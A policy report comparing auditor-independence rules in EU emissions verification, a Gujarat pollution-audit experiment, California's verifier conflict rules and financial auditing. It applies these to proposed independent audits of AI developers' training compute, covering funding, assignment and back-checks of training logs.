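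Changing the lead auditor within a firm loses less knowledge than changing firms, because the new auditor can read the firm's whole file. Under the ETS2 rules, a fuel supplier must give a new verifier the previous year's verification report, but not the old firm's internal file. However, the AVR requires a site visit when a firm verifies an installation's emissions for the first time, and a new lead auditor at the same firm does not trigger one. At simple gas-fired sites that qualify for a waiver of the yearly visit, a new lead auditor could complete their first verification without ever having been there, as long as the firm had visited in one of the previous two years.

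A detailed file can also weaken the fresh look that rotation is meant to provide, because the new lead auditor may accept its explanations as readily as the person who wrote them. The firm could ask new lead auditors to list the main risks before they open the old file. This would take extra days early in the year, when verifiers are already working towards the 31 March deadline.

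## Who chooses and pays the verifier, in the EU and in an experiment in Gujarat

In the EU, the operator chooses and pays the verifier, and it can pick a different firm the next year. This gives the verifier a reason to be easy to work with, even when the lead auditor is replaced after five years. EU law allows this arrangement but regulates the contract, mainly by controlling how much time the verifier spends on the work. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed both who chose the auditor and who paid, and the auditors became much more truthful.

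### How EU rules control the time spent on an audit

Before accepting a job, a verifier must assess the risks, make sure it has suitable people and work out how much time the job needs. Under Article 9 of the AVR, the verifier must consider how complex the site, the monitoring plan and the operator's data systems are, where the operator keeps its data, and how large an error counts as material.

The size of a site is a poor guide to how long verification takes. In its 2013 note on time allocation, the European Commission says that a large gas-fired power station whose only data source is 12 invoices may need less time than a smaller site with complicated records. The largest sites do need more intensive checks, because an error there is material at 2% of reported emissions instead of 5%. The Commission therefore rules out standard hours for each industry. It adds that a verifier that did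 last year's audit can plan this year's faster, although the detailed checking takes about as long as before. This gives the current verifier a small price advantage over a newcomer.

When the verifier signs the contract, it may have seen little more than the monitoring plan and a draft report. This is why the AVR requires the clause on extra time, which also applies if the operator's systems are more complicated than expected. The Commission's note advises against any fixed fee that the parties can't change later.

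Suppose a verifier quotes ten days at €1,000 a day for a factory, then finds that readings from one fuel meter have not been recorded since August. Tracing the missing fuel through invoices takes four more days. Under a fixed fee of €10,000, the verifier would earn about €714 a day if it did the extra work and €1,000 a day if it ignored the gap. With the clause, it can do the extra work and charge €14,000, which is still €1,000 a day.

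The clause also makes underpriced audits less dangerous. A verifier might win the job by quoting six days for work that needs ten. But the European Commission warns in its ETS2 guidance that a verifier may not do less work because the contract allows too little time. The verifier has to ask for the other four days, so the operator pays the full price in the end. An operator that refuses may be left without a verified report and have to accept the authority's estimate.

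The verifier must also record the time it allocated. Under the 2013 note, it should justify to the independent reviewer any difference between planned and actual time, especially if the team finished early.

But the clause protects the verifier's income only for the current year. An operator that expected to be billed for ten days and was billed for 14 can hire someone else next time, and the verifier knows this. The clause also covers the number of hours but not the hourly rate, so a firm can still compete by charging very little and sending its cheapest staff, provided they meet the competence requirements.

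### Fees that EU law leaves open

The most direct way to corrupt a verifier would be a contingent fee, such as €10,000 for the audit and another €5,000 if the operator gets a clean opinion. The AVR's articles on contracts, time and impartiality (8, 9 and 43) don't mention such fees. But they would almost certainly be illegal, because Article 43 forbids work that poses an unacceptable risk to the verifier's impartiality, and it is hard to think of a clearer example. An express ban would make enforcement easier, but an operator could still offer much the same reward without saying so, by renewing the contract whenever the audit goes smoothly. No rule can stop this while operators choose their verifiers.

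These articles don't set a minimum fee either, or limit the share of a verifier's income that may come from one client. The only payment Article 43 covers is the commission for referring clients. The closest rule is still ISO 14065's general duty to review sources of income. Financial auditors do face limits on the share of fees from one client (see the section on financial auditing).

EU authorities have other ways to catch a verifier that goes easy on its clients. Each November, verifiers tell their accreditation body where and when they plan to work and who will be on each team. The accreditation body then schedules witness audits, in which its assessors watch a verifier at a client's site. The authority that receives the emissions reports can also review them and inspect the sites. The European Commission wrote in 2012 that some countries reviewed every report and others only a selection.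 If an authority has evidence that a verifier broke the rules, the accreditation body must respond within three months.

A witness audit shows how well a verifier can work, but the verifier may work differently when unobserved. The experiment in Gujarat measured that difference directly.

### The audit market in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied an audit system that Gujarat's High Court introduced in 1996. As in the EU ETS, the audited plant hired and paid its auditor. For a plant with high pollution potential, a private audit firm visited three times a year and measured pollutants in the plant's waste water and chimney gases. The firm sent its report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

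Auditors, plants and the regulator in Gujarat all told the researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, despite strict formal safeguards. An audit team could take on at most 15 plants a year, and the regulator could withdraw a firm's certificate for false reports. A firm could audit the same plant for no more than three years in a row, whereas an EU verifier can keep a client indefinitely. Rotating firms did little to help, probably because a plant that had to change firms could choose another lenient one.

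The researchers estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant, including laboratory tests, cost about 40,000 rupees. But auditors and plants said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300), and plants that disclosed a payment had paid 24,000 on average. At those prices, many auditors must have reported readings they never took. The regulator hardly used the reports, and local industry went to court, unsuccessfully, to have the audits abolished because nobody followed them up.

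### What the experiment changed

The researchers worked with the regulator in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. They randomly placed half of the plants in a reformed audit system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other half in the ordinary one. After they removed plants that turned out not to need an audit, 473 remained, 233 in the reformed system and 240 in the ordinary one. Most were textile factories.

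In the reformed system, a plant could no longer choose its auditor. The researchers invited every certified firm to take part and got more applicants than they needed. They divided the plants among the applicants at random, giving more plants to firms with more certified teams.

The plants also stopped paying the auditors. The researchers paid them from a central pool instead, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, nearly twice the usual price. By their estimate, taking and analysing the samples properly added about 26,000 rupees to an audit firm's costs, more than the 21,000-rupee increase in the fee.

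To test the auditors' honesty, the researchers had staff from engineering colleges repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. For these back-checks, the staff arrived unannounced, usually within two weeks of the audit, and measured the same pollutants at the same points. The colleges were certified for a different class of plant, so they could never audit these plants.

In the second year, the researchers also paid for accuracy. For each pollutant, they took the auditor's reading minus the back-check and divided it by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the back-check readings varied. They then combined the results:

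score = (average difference for water pollutants + average difference for air pollutants) ÷ 2

A score of zero meant the auditor matched the back-checks on average. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so the average fee was still 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers sent the same colleges to a sample of plants in the ordinary system. The auditors there had no warning that this might happen.

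### More truthful reports and less pollution

The two systems produced very different reports:

| Measure | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors falsely put within the legal limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
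| Average gap between auditors and back-checks, in standard deviations | −0.30 | −0.09 |

Here "just below" means between 75% and 100% of the limit, which for particulate matter (soot and dust) was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the ordinary system, auditors reported only 7% of plants as above this limit, while 59% exceeded it in the back-checks. The auditors also failed to identify some very clean plants. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a number just under the limit was cheaper than measuring a very low one.

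Some plants may have caused part of the gap by running their filters only on audit days, since they knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-check would happen. Even an honest auditor would then have reported lower emissions than the back-check found. But emissions vary too much for so many plants to land just under the limit, and the low price of audits also suggests that auditors invented readings.

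Auditors in the reformed system were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. Some firms audited plants in both systems, and the same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the reformed system. The reform therefore did not work simply by attracting honest firms. A smaller comparison that also took the back-checks into account found a difference in the same direction, but that difference could have been due to chance.

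Plants in the reformed system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants in the ordinary system. Most of the improvement was in waste water, and the fall in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which was also too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, perhaps because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system also affect the estimate. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the drop in pollution shrank to 0.11 standard deviations.

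Plant owners had good reason to fear an accurate report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one plant in ten in the year before the experiment. Truthful audits would probably have had much less effect if the regulator had never punished anyone.

### What the trial cannot show

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the trial did not measure each one's effect. They had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they argue that some parts would fail alone. Without back-checks, a plant could bribe even a well-paid auditor. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win business by being lenient. An assigned auditor whose fee didn't cover the laboratory work would still be tempted to invent readings.

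The evidence on individual parts of the reform is weaker. Reported pollution at plants in the reformed system fell during 2009, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants just as the accuracy payments began at the start of 2010. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the payments, so another change at that time could explain the jump. Audit firms also reported more accurately at ordinary plants if one of their clients among those plants had recently had a back-check.

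Two older studies that Duflo and colleagues cite are consistent with these findings. One found that higher wages reduced corruption in hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires only when audits were fairly likely. The other compared two agencies' credit ratings of the same companies. The rated companies paid one agency, and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. This suggests that payment by the client matters outside pollution audits too, although the comparison was not an experiment.

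The trial also didn't test a fund that audited companies pay into. The researchers raised the money themselves, so no plant could threaten to stop contributing. They also assigned the auditors at random. A permanent agency would face lobbying over both the funding and the assignments. The experiment lasted only two years, which gave plants and auditors little time to find ways around its rules.

The 29% figure is also weak evidence about the EU ETS, where verifiers face yearly inspections and authorities use the reports to decide how many allowances an operator owes. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to other sectors or countries. The trial's most useful lesson for other fields is that the same audit firms, with the same staff and certificates, reported more honestly when someone other than the companies they audited chose them, paid them and checked their work.

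### A central fund for compute audits

The following is an inference from the Gujarat experiment and the EU rules. A later section covers others' proposals for who should pay AI auditors.

A law would first have to require each developer to accept the auditor a public body assigns and to hand over its logs. Developers would object, sometimes with good reason, that an assigned auditor might leak their trade secrets. But if they could reject auditors freely, they would in effect be choosing them again. The public body would therefore need to rule on each objection and accept only specific reasons, such as a conflict of interest or a security problem.

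Random assignment would also need enough auditors to choose from. In 2010, 34 firms were auditing plants in the Gujarat trial, so a plant could hardly guess which one it would get. If only four firms could audit compute and two had conflicts with a developer, the draw would be between the other two, and the developer could stay on friendly terms with both.

Setting the fee for a compute audit would be harder than in Gujarat, where the regulator already had a price list for sampling and the researchers could add a small margin. Nobody has a comparable price list for reading training logs. A flat fee suits a job with three visits and a fixed set of measurements, but a compute audit is more like verifying a complicated site, for which the European Commission advises against fixed fees. The fund could pay for an agreed number of hours and approve more when the auditor found gaps. Auditors could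 then ask for more time without annoying the developer, but the fund would have to watch for auditors who invented work.

A fund with few contributors can have the same weakness as an audit firm with few clients. Suppose that auditing five developers costs $10 million a year. If they share the cost equally, each provides a fifth of the fund's income. If they pay in proportion to the chips they own, and the largest developer owns 40% of them, it provides $4 million. That developer couldn't dismiss its auditor, but it could pay late, challenge the levy in court or lobby to have it cut. The fund's managers would know this when they ruled on a dispute over the developer's figures.

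This problem is easier to fix in a fund than in an audit firm. The law could require developers to pay the levy in advance. A reserve of $10 million would replace the largest developer's payments for two and a half years, long enough to outlast most disputes. The government could also pay for the audits from general taxation, but the fund would then depend on the legislature's yearly budget.

The levy shouldn't depend on the result of the audit. If only developers above 10^26 operations had to pay, the fund would gain a contributor each time an auditor found a developer over the threshold. Charging every developer above a much lower threshold, such as 10^25, and auditing them all would be safer. An auditor would then also check the developer in the earlier example that reported 9.85 × 10^25 operations.

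If a full fund proved impossible, keeping assignment would probably be better than keeping central payment. Duflo and colleagues point out that central payment alone would still let plants shop for a favourable auditor. A developer that paid a set fee to an auditor it hadn't chosen would have much less to bargain with, though the trial did not test this arrangement. Under either reform, an engineer who audits a developer this year may still hope to work there next year. A cooling-off period would address that more directly than changing who pays the fee.

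### Checking the audit of a finished training run

Back-checks would be the hardest part of the Gujarat reform to copy. A second team can measure a chimney again ten days after the audit because it still emits smoke, but a training run can't be measured again once it has ended. The run in the earlier example used 30,000 chips for 100 days, or 72 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, repeating it would cost $144 million, and the repeat would show only how much compute such a run needs, not how much the developer had used.

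A second auditor could recalculate the total from the same logs. This would catch arithmetic mistakes and careless work, but if the logs were incomplete, both auditors would miss the same hours. The second auditor could also restart training from a saved copy of the model and measure utilisation. Doing this for an hour on all 30,000 chips would cost about $60,000 at the same price. The test could help settle whether 38% or 40% was more plausible, but it couldn't show how many days the original run lasted or how many failed attempts came before it.

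Collecting evidence during training would be better. For example, a back-checker could pick 20 of the 100 days at random and on each one copy the record of which chips were working on which job. After the run, the back-checker would compare these copies with the developer's final log. If the log left out six whole days, there would be about a 75% chance that at least one of the 20 copies came from a missing day. The developer would have to announce large runs in advance, and the copies would have to be stored where the developer couldn't change them.

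The number of audits also matters. In Gujarat, auditors filed more than 13,000 readings over two years, so a 20% sample was large enough to reveal a pattern. With five compute audits a year and a 20% chance of a back-check for each, about one year in three would pass without any. Back-checking a sample of every audit would make more sense, as in the example of the 20 days.

The back-checkers should not compete with the auditors for work, which is why the engineering colleges suited Gujarat well. University or government computing centres might back-check compute audits, since their staff read similar logs every day. But some of these centres may receive chips or research money from AI developers, so they would need to declare such ties too.

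The fund would have to wait until back-checkers had their own evidence before paying auditors for accuracy. With three or four audit firms, it couldn't sort them into quarters as the researchers did, but it could pay a bonus to any auditor whose figure came within, say, 2% of the back-check. If the auditor and back-checker both took their figures from the developer's log, an auditor would earn the bonus by copying the log and might lose it by adding hours missing from the log.

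## California's graded conflict rules and limit on how long a verification firm may stay

Companies in California's emissions programme also choose and pay their own verifiers, but the state reviews each choice. A verification firm must tell the California Air Resources Board (CARB) about its ties to a client, and CARB can forbid it to do the work. The firm must also stop verifying that client's emissions after six years, even if its team leader has changed.

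About 800 facilities and other businesses report their emissions to CARB each year, and verifiers check most of those reports, according to CARB's *Updated Informative Digest*. The reported data support Cap-and-Invest, the state's equivalent of the EU ETS.

CARB's amendments to its verification rules took effect on 1 September 2026, according to its *Mandatory Reporting of Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2026). They first apply to the verification of 2026 data, which companies report in 2027 (Trinity Consultants, *CARB MRR and Cap and Invest Amendments*, 2026). Trinity, a verification and consulting firm, also lists the main points on which CARB departed from its January proposal. None of them concerns conflicts of interest, so CARB probably adopted the conflict-of-interest changes as proposed.

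### High, medium and low conflicts

Section 95133 of title 17 of California's regulations grades the potential for a conflict of interest between a verifier and a particular client. The details below, including the money limit, come from the version before the 2026 amendments. In January, CARB proposed widening the high grade and listed no change to the money limit.

A firm whose conflict of interest is rated **high** may not verify the client. The rating applies, for example, if the two companies have a manager or board member in common, or if a senior manager of one has worked for the other in the past five years. On its form *Verification Body Conflict of Interest* (2019), CARB asks for the person's name, their position at each company and the months in which the two jobs overlapped.

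The other main ground is services provided to the client, also within the past five years. They include designing or maintaining the client's emissions data system, developing its emission factors, writing its greenhouse gas procedures and advising it on carbon markets. The list also covers bookkeeping and legal services, which makes it much broader than the EU's ban on consulting and technical assistance. It applies to work by the firm's staff, its related companies and members of the verification team.

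A firm is rated **low** for conflict of interest if it has no high conflict and any other work it did for the client in the past five years was worth less than 20% of the proposed verification fee.

A **medium** conflict is anything between high and low, as well as any family or personal relationship between the verifier's people and the client's. The firm may do the work if CARB accepts its plan for dealing with the conflict.

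Suppose a firm quotes $30,000 to verify a refinery's emissions. The limit on its other work for the refinery is then $6,000 over five years. A $5,000 noise survey three years ago would leave the conflict low, but a $12,000 survey would make it medium. If the firm had built the refinery's emissions database for $500, the conflict would be high, because the dollar limit doesn't apply to services on the forbidden list.

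Because the limit is a percentage of the verification fee, a firm that cuts its price makes its conflict look worse. At a fee of $20,000, the $5,000 survey would also be a medium conflict. This discourages firms from selling cheap verifications to win better-paid work later, although a firm could also avoid the medium grade by charging more. The limit does not measure how much the firm depends on the client. A verifier that earned 90% of its income from verifying one refinery, and sold it nothing else, could still have a low conflict.

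The 2026 amendments widened the high grade to cover firms that have provided compliance services for the Low Carbon Fuel Standard, a separate Californian programme that regulates transport fuels. A fuel company reports many of the same volumes under both programmes, so a firm that helped with one report might later verify its own figures in the other.

CARB had been more lenient when it wrote conflict rules for the fuel standard. The version in the California Code of Regulations treated certain services that would normally create a high conflict as medium conflicts until 31 August 2023, probably because many of the people who understood the fuel standard had learned it by advising fuel companies. A compute law could make a similar exception while the auditing profession is new, with an end date so that the exception doesn't become permanent.

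### What happens before and after the work

The verification firm first rates its own conflict of interest as high, medium or low and lists its past and present dealings with the client, including work by related companies and subcontractors. Lead verifiers have filed these assessments through CARB's online reporting tool starting with the 2019 data (CARB, 2021).

A verification firm that reports a medium conflict must also submit a mitigation plan. The plan must show that the firm has removed anyone with a conflict from the job and kept them away from it. If the conflict lies with a whole department or a subcontractor, the plan must show that the firm has separated the department into an independent company or dropped the subcontractor. The plan must also address any other source of conflict.

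These measures suit some medium conflicts better than others. If a verifier's brother manages the refinery's boilers, sending a different verifier solves most of the problem. This does much less about the $12,000 survey, because the firm has been paid no matter who visits the site, and it may hope for another contract.

CARB's Executive Officer, the head of its staff, then decides whether the firm may proceed. This decision covers one firm's work for one client, whereas accreditation covers the firm's general competence. Until this year, even a firm with no ties to the client had to wait for approval. CARB's *Notice of Public Hearing to Consider Proposed Amendments to the Regulation* (2026) proposed letting low-conflict verifications begin before approval. This would save time before the 10 August deadline, but each firm would decide for itself whether it qualified, and a firm that wrongly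 called its conflict low could be well into the work before CARB noticed.

The firm must keep looking for new conflicts during the verification and for a year afterwards, and report any it finds to CARB. If it signs another contract with the client during that year, it must tell CARB within 30 days. California doesn't ban the later contract outright, but a verifier that hopes to be hired as a consultant knows it will have to report the job. Article 43 of the AVR sets no comparable period after a verification.

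CARB's 2026 accreditation orders also require individual verifiers to keep their conflict information accurate and up to date, and to cooperate with any audit of their work. CARB can withdraw accreditation or set aside a verification, which means the client needs a new one. These are strong powers, but they don't show how often CARB rejects a firm or a mitigation plan. A published rejection rate would be useful evidence, since a system that approved everything would be little more than a filing requirement.

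### Six years with one firm

The California Code of Regulations' *Requirements for Verification of Emissions Data Reports* (2024) prohibits a company from using the same verification firm, or the same individual verifiers, for more than six consecutive years. Because the limit applies to individuals as well as firms, a verifier who moves to another firm can't restart the count for the same client.

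Other kinds of audit also count toward the six-year limit. If a firm certifies a factory's environmental management system under impartiality rules like California's, the six years start when that contract is signed, even if the firm has yet to verify any emissions there. The six years don't restart if the factory is sold.

The six-year limit used to allow a seventh verification because it ran from the signing of the first contract to the submission of the last verification statement. A firm that signed on 1 July 2020 and finished its first verification by 10 August could do one each summer and submit a seventh by 30 June 2026, just within six years. The 2026 amendments added a limit of six consecutive verifications, which prevents this.

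A company that changes verification firms can't return to the old one for at least three years, whether it had to change or chose to. California would therefore not allow the European verifier's plan to bring lead auditors back after one year away.

A company that changes firms must also have a full verification the next time. Companies normally need one in the first year of each compliance period (2024 to 2026, for example) and may choose a less intensive verification in the other years if the first went well. Requiring a new firm to start with a full verification makes it harder for that firm to rely on its predecessor's conclusions, but it also makes switching in the middle of a period more expensive. A company can avoid the extra expense by switching at the start of a period, when it needs a full verification anyway.

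### How many firms there are

In July 2026, CARB's *Mandatory GHG Reporting* list of verification bodies had 30 firms, one still awaiting accreditation. The other 29 had about 170 verifiers, if nobody is listed under two firms. Even if all 800 reports needed checking, there would be fewer than five per verifier each year.

Ashworth Leininger and Trinity each have 13 verifiers, while six accredited firms have only two each. Unlike the EU, CARB doesn't accredit one-person firms. A firm needs at least two accredited lead verifiers and five full-time employees, according to CARB's (2024) accreditation orders for the fuel standard, which borrow the emissions programme's criteria.

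Companies in specialised industries have had fewer verifiers to choose from. A cement or glass works needed a verifier with an extra accreditation in process emissions, which come from chemical reactions rather than burning fuel. Only 17 of the 29 accredited firms had such a specialist, and nine of those had just one. In January, CARB proposed removing this requirement. That would let more firms take the work, though some of their verifiers will know less about cement kilns.

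The California Council for Environmental and Economic Balance (CCEEB), a coalition of business, labour and public leaders, made the clearest complaint about a shortage of verifiers. Its *Comments regarding Proposed Amendments to the Regulation for the Mandatory Reporting* (2026) asked CARB to reconsider the new rule on fuel-standard services because "the pool of eligible verifiers is limited" while state and federal verification requirements are growing. CCEEB gave no figures, and its members include companies that would have to replace their verifiers.

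Judging by CARB's list of accredited firms, the new rule alone is unlikely to cause a shortage of verifiers. At least 24 firms have a specialist accredited in oil and gas systems, as refinery work requires. A firm loses only the clients it has advised, and few refineries are likely to have hired more than a handful of these firms for fuel-standard work. But the rule may most affect companies that hired the best-known consultancies, and a two-person firm may have no time for a large refinery in July.

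Some firms will have to choose whether to sell a client consulting or verification. Trinity Consultants' *California Third-Party Verification Services* (2025) advertises more than 50 verifications a year, and the firm also sells environmental consulting. Once Trinity gives a client advice that falls under the high conflict grade, it can't verify that client's emissions for five years. If consulting pays better, strict rules may lead firms to give up verification, which would leave fewer verifiers to hire.

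Recruitment is also slow. CARB held accreditation training for new verifiers in November 2020 and February 2024, and its *Mandatory GHG Reporting* page on verification lists the next session for February 2027. Someone who misses a session may have to wait about three years. CARB could therefore enlarge the pool of verifiers by holding training more often, without relaxing any conflict rule.

### What each rule does to the choice of firms

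California and the EU differ in who decides, what a firm can fix and who has to leave:

| | EU ETS | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges conflicts before work starts | The verifier | CARB, though low-conflict work may start before it decides |
| Conflicts that a firm can fix | No set grades; the firm removes conflicted staff and manages other risks | Medium ones, with a plan that CARB accepts |
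| Who must rotate | The lead auditor, after five years at a factory | The firm and its verifiers, after six years |
| When a three-year break applies | After five consecutive years | After any change of firm |

Prior approval hardly reduces the pool of verifiers, because it excludes only firms that would have broken the conflict rules anyway. Its main drawback is delay, but it can also spare a client from discovering in September that its verifier had a conflict and must be replaced. The regulator needs enough staff to read the files, which is easier with few clients. CARB may have several hundred pairings of verifier and client to consider each year, while a compute regulator might have five or ten.

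California's medium grade allows some firms that a flat ban would exclude, such as the one that did the $12,000 survey. But its high grade excludes more firms than the EU's ban does, because it covers more services and counts work from the past five years. A firm that wrote a factory's emissions procedures three years ago and then left could argue that it may verify the factory's emissions under the EU's rules, but not under California's. A regulator with few auditors could keep the medium grade and shorten the list of high-conflict services to work that the auditor would have to check.

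Firm rotation excludes the most auditors, because it removes even a firm that has done nothing wrong and has no other conflict. Even so, a company needs only two eligible firms if it keeps each one for the full six years. Firm A verifies years one to six and firm B verifies years seven to twelve, after which A has been away long enough to return.

The arrangement can fail if A advises the company after its turn as verifier ends. Advice in the high grade that ends in year seven no longer counts by year 13, but advice that continues into year nine blocks A until the end of year 14, so the company needs a third firm. A verifier that has just lost a client for six years has a strong incentive to sell it other services, so the rotation rule and the five-year rule can together exclude more firms than either would alone.

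California's rotation rule makes no exception for a shortage of verifiers. The company must find a different firm and still meet the deadline, so if only one firm were eligible, the company would have no lawful verifier in year seven. With 29 accredited firms, this is unlikely to matter, but a compute law that copied the rule would need to specify what happens when no other firm is available. Rotating only the lead auditor, as the EU does, avoids the problem but does not reduce the firm's interest in keeping the client.

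## Financial auditing, where four firms audit most large companies

A Californian refinery can choose from more than 20 verification firms, but a large listed company has, in practice, only four auditors to choose from: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, known as the Big Four. All four also sell tax advice and consulting to companies they might later audit. The EU and the US have regulated these firms' independence for decades, which shows what happens to strict rules when there are few auditors.

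### Four firms and most of the fees

In 2024, the Big Four audited 87% of the FTSE 350, the largest companies listed in London, and earned 98% of the fees. These figures come from *Audit market and competition developments 2025 Update* (2025), a yearly review by the UK's audit regulator, the FRC. The latest EU-wide figures are for 2021 and cover "public-interest entities", which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers. Ciferi's *European Audit Market Report 2025* (2025) takes them from a European Commission report.

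| Market | Big Four's share of audits | Big Four's share of audit fees |
|---|---|---|
| FTSE 350 companies, 2024 | 87% | 98% |
| UK public-interest entities, 2024 | 60% | 91% |
| EU public-interest entities, 2021 | 59% | 86% |

In the US, the Big Four firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the listed market, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026).

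The Big Four's share of fees is larger than their share of audits because smaller firms mostly audit smaller companies. The FRC's percentages imply that the average FTSE 350 audit costs about seven times as much at a Big Four firm as elsewhere. The ten largest fees make up 31% of the £1.37 billion total, an average of about £42 million each, and few firms outside the Big Four have the staff for an audit of that size.

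Smaller firms are winning more audits of smaller companies, and their share of UK public-interest audits rose from 22% in 2020 to 40% in 2024. But all 29 FTSE 350 companies that changed auditor in 2024 moved from one Big Four firm to another. AB magazine's *Fingers in PIEs* reports that the British government has shelved its planned audit reforms.

### What an EU auditor may sell and earn

The main EU rules are in Regulation 537/2014. An auditor of a public-interest entity may not keep the client's books, run its payroll, value its assets, carry out its internal audits, take part in its management, or design its financial controls or accounting software. The regulation also bans most tax and legal work, although member states may allow some tax and valuation services that have no material effect on the accounts. These bans apply to every firm in the auditor's international network and cover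 services to the client's parent and subsidiaries in the EU as well as to the client.

For most services, the ban starts on the first day of the period under audit and ends when the auditor issues its report. For designing controls and accounting software, it also covers the financial year before that period. (The regulation as first published applied the extra year to legal services, until a later correction moved it.) A firm that installed a bank's accounting system in 2026 could not audit the bank's 2027 accounts, but it could audit those for 2028 if its other ties to the bank allowed. Even after this waiting period, an auditor must assess whether its old work threatens its independence. The AVR has no such waiting period.

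Unlike the AVR, the regulation expressly bans contingent fees. The client's audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the audit, must approve each other service that the auditor may still sell. Once the auditor has sold such services for three consecutive years, the fees for them may not exceed 70% of the average audit fee over the last three years. If a company paid €4 million, €5 million and €6 million for its last three audits, it could buy up to €3.5 million of other services from its auditor the next year.

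The cap covers only the audit firm, not the rest of its network. It applies only after three consecutive years of non-audit sales, so a year without them seems to restart the count. It also leaves each Big Four firm free to advise the companies that the other three audit. Firms that audit public-interest entities earn an average of 67% of their revenue from non-audit services, according to the European Commission's *Closing keynote speech* (2025).

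A separate test measures how much an audit firm depends on one client. If a client provides more than 15% of the firm's total fees in each of three consecutive years, the firm must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards with it. The committee must then consider having a second audit firm review the work before the auditor issues its report. If the share stays above 15%, the committee decides whether the auditor may continue for up to two more years.

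The 15% threshold therefore triggers the rules without capping the share of a firm's income that can come from one client. A client can provide 16% or even 60% of that income for about five years before the law requires the two to separate. Until then, the client's own directors make the decisions. These directors are supposed to be more independent than the managers who prepare the accounts, but they answer to the same company.

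The 15% test would hardly affect the largest firms. PwC earned 28% of the £1.47 billion that UK public-interest entities paid for audits in 2024, or about £410 million. A £42 million audit would be about a tenth of that, and a much smaller share of PwC's total income. A firm with an income of £100 million that won the same audit would get about 30% of its new total income from it. The test therefore makes it harder for smaller firms to compete for the largest audits, where companies have the least choice of auditor. New compute audit firms would face the same difficulty, as a later section shows.

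A test based on the whole firm's income can also miss a partner's dependence on one client. In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The fees for other services would probably have exceeded today's EU cap. But the $52 million total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm would have passed the 15% test, even though losing Enron would have been disastrous for the partner in charge of its audit.

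US law now deals with part of this problem. Under the US securities regulator's independence rules (SEC, 2021), a firm is not independent if one of its audit partners is paid for selling other services to an audit client. A compute law could copy this rule without excluding anyone from the pool of auditors.

### How long firms and partners may stay

The EU requires a public-interest entity to change its audit firm after ten years. A member state may set a shorter limit. It may also extend the limit to 20 years if the entity holds a public tender after the first ten, or to 24 if the entity appoints a second firm to share the audit. In exceptional cases, the national authority can add two more years.

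The US does not require companies to rotate audit firms. Congress tightened audit law in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, but heavy lobbying by accountants limited the rotation requirement to individual partners, according to Treasury & Risk's *A New Spin for Audit* (2011). The SEC (2003) then set a limit of five years for the lead and concurring partners and seven years for other partners covered by the rule. The concurring partner reviews the work much as an independent reviewer does in the EU ETS.

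| Who must leave | Longest term | Minimum break |
|---|---|---|
| EU audit firm | 10 years, or up to 20 or 24 with an extension | 4 years |
| EU partner who leads the audit or signs the report | 7 years | 3 years |
| US lead or concurring partner | 5 years | 5 years |
| Other US audit partners | 7 years | 2 years |

Financial regulators have already dealt with some of the same loopholes that exist in the EU ETS. *Duration of the audit engagement* (2019), by CEAOB, a committee of EU audit regulators, strongly recommends that when a firm leaves a client and returns within four years, its earlier years be added to the later ones instead of starting a new count. If accreditation bodies counted lead auditors' years in the same way, the verifier that planned four years on and one year off would gain nothing from the year off.

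The CEAOB also advises firms not to let a partner who has rotated off an audit serve as its reviewer during the break. The European Commission tolerates this swap of roles at verifiers with two lead auditors. Neither body's guidance is binding, but the CEAOB's suggests that the swap is a concession to small firms rather than good practice.

In the US, changing firms doesn't reset the limit on how long a partner may lead a company's audit. The SEC's *Application of the Commission's Rules on Auditor Independence* gives the example of a partner who leads a company's audit for three years, then joins another firm and takes the client along. The partner may lead the audit for only two more years.

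To help preserve the old firm's knowledge, EU law also requires the departing auditor to give its successor access to the detailed reports it wrote for the audit committee in earlier years. A new verifier gets less than this under ETS2.

### The US exemption for very small firms

An audit firm with three partners can't easily replace two of them every five years. The SEC therefore exempts a firm from partner rotation if it meets three conditions:

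- It has fewer than five audit clients that are "issuers", which are broadly companies with publicly traded securities.
- It has fewer than ten partners.
- The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US audit regulator, reviews each audit that would otherwise break the rotation rule at least once every three years.

SEC staff count all equity partners toward the limit on partners, including those who work only in tax or consulting, and anyone else with equivalent responsibility. The firm checks at the end of each calendar year whether it still qualifies. If it has taken on a fifth client or a tenth partner, each lead partner may finish one more annual audit and each concurring partner two more, however long they have served. Its other audit partners start a new count of seven years.

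Under the exemption, the same partner can stay, but an outsider checks the work. The PCAOB already has to inspect every firm that audits public companies at least once every three years, and the largest firms every year. The exemption also requires inspectors to review every audit with an overdue partner, rather than choosing only one or two of the firm's audits. This takes little of their time because the firm has at most four public-company clients. Like the back-checks in Gujarat, the reviews test the auditor's work directly, although an inspector who reads the audit file sees only the evidence that the auditor collected.

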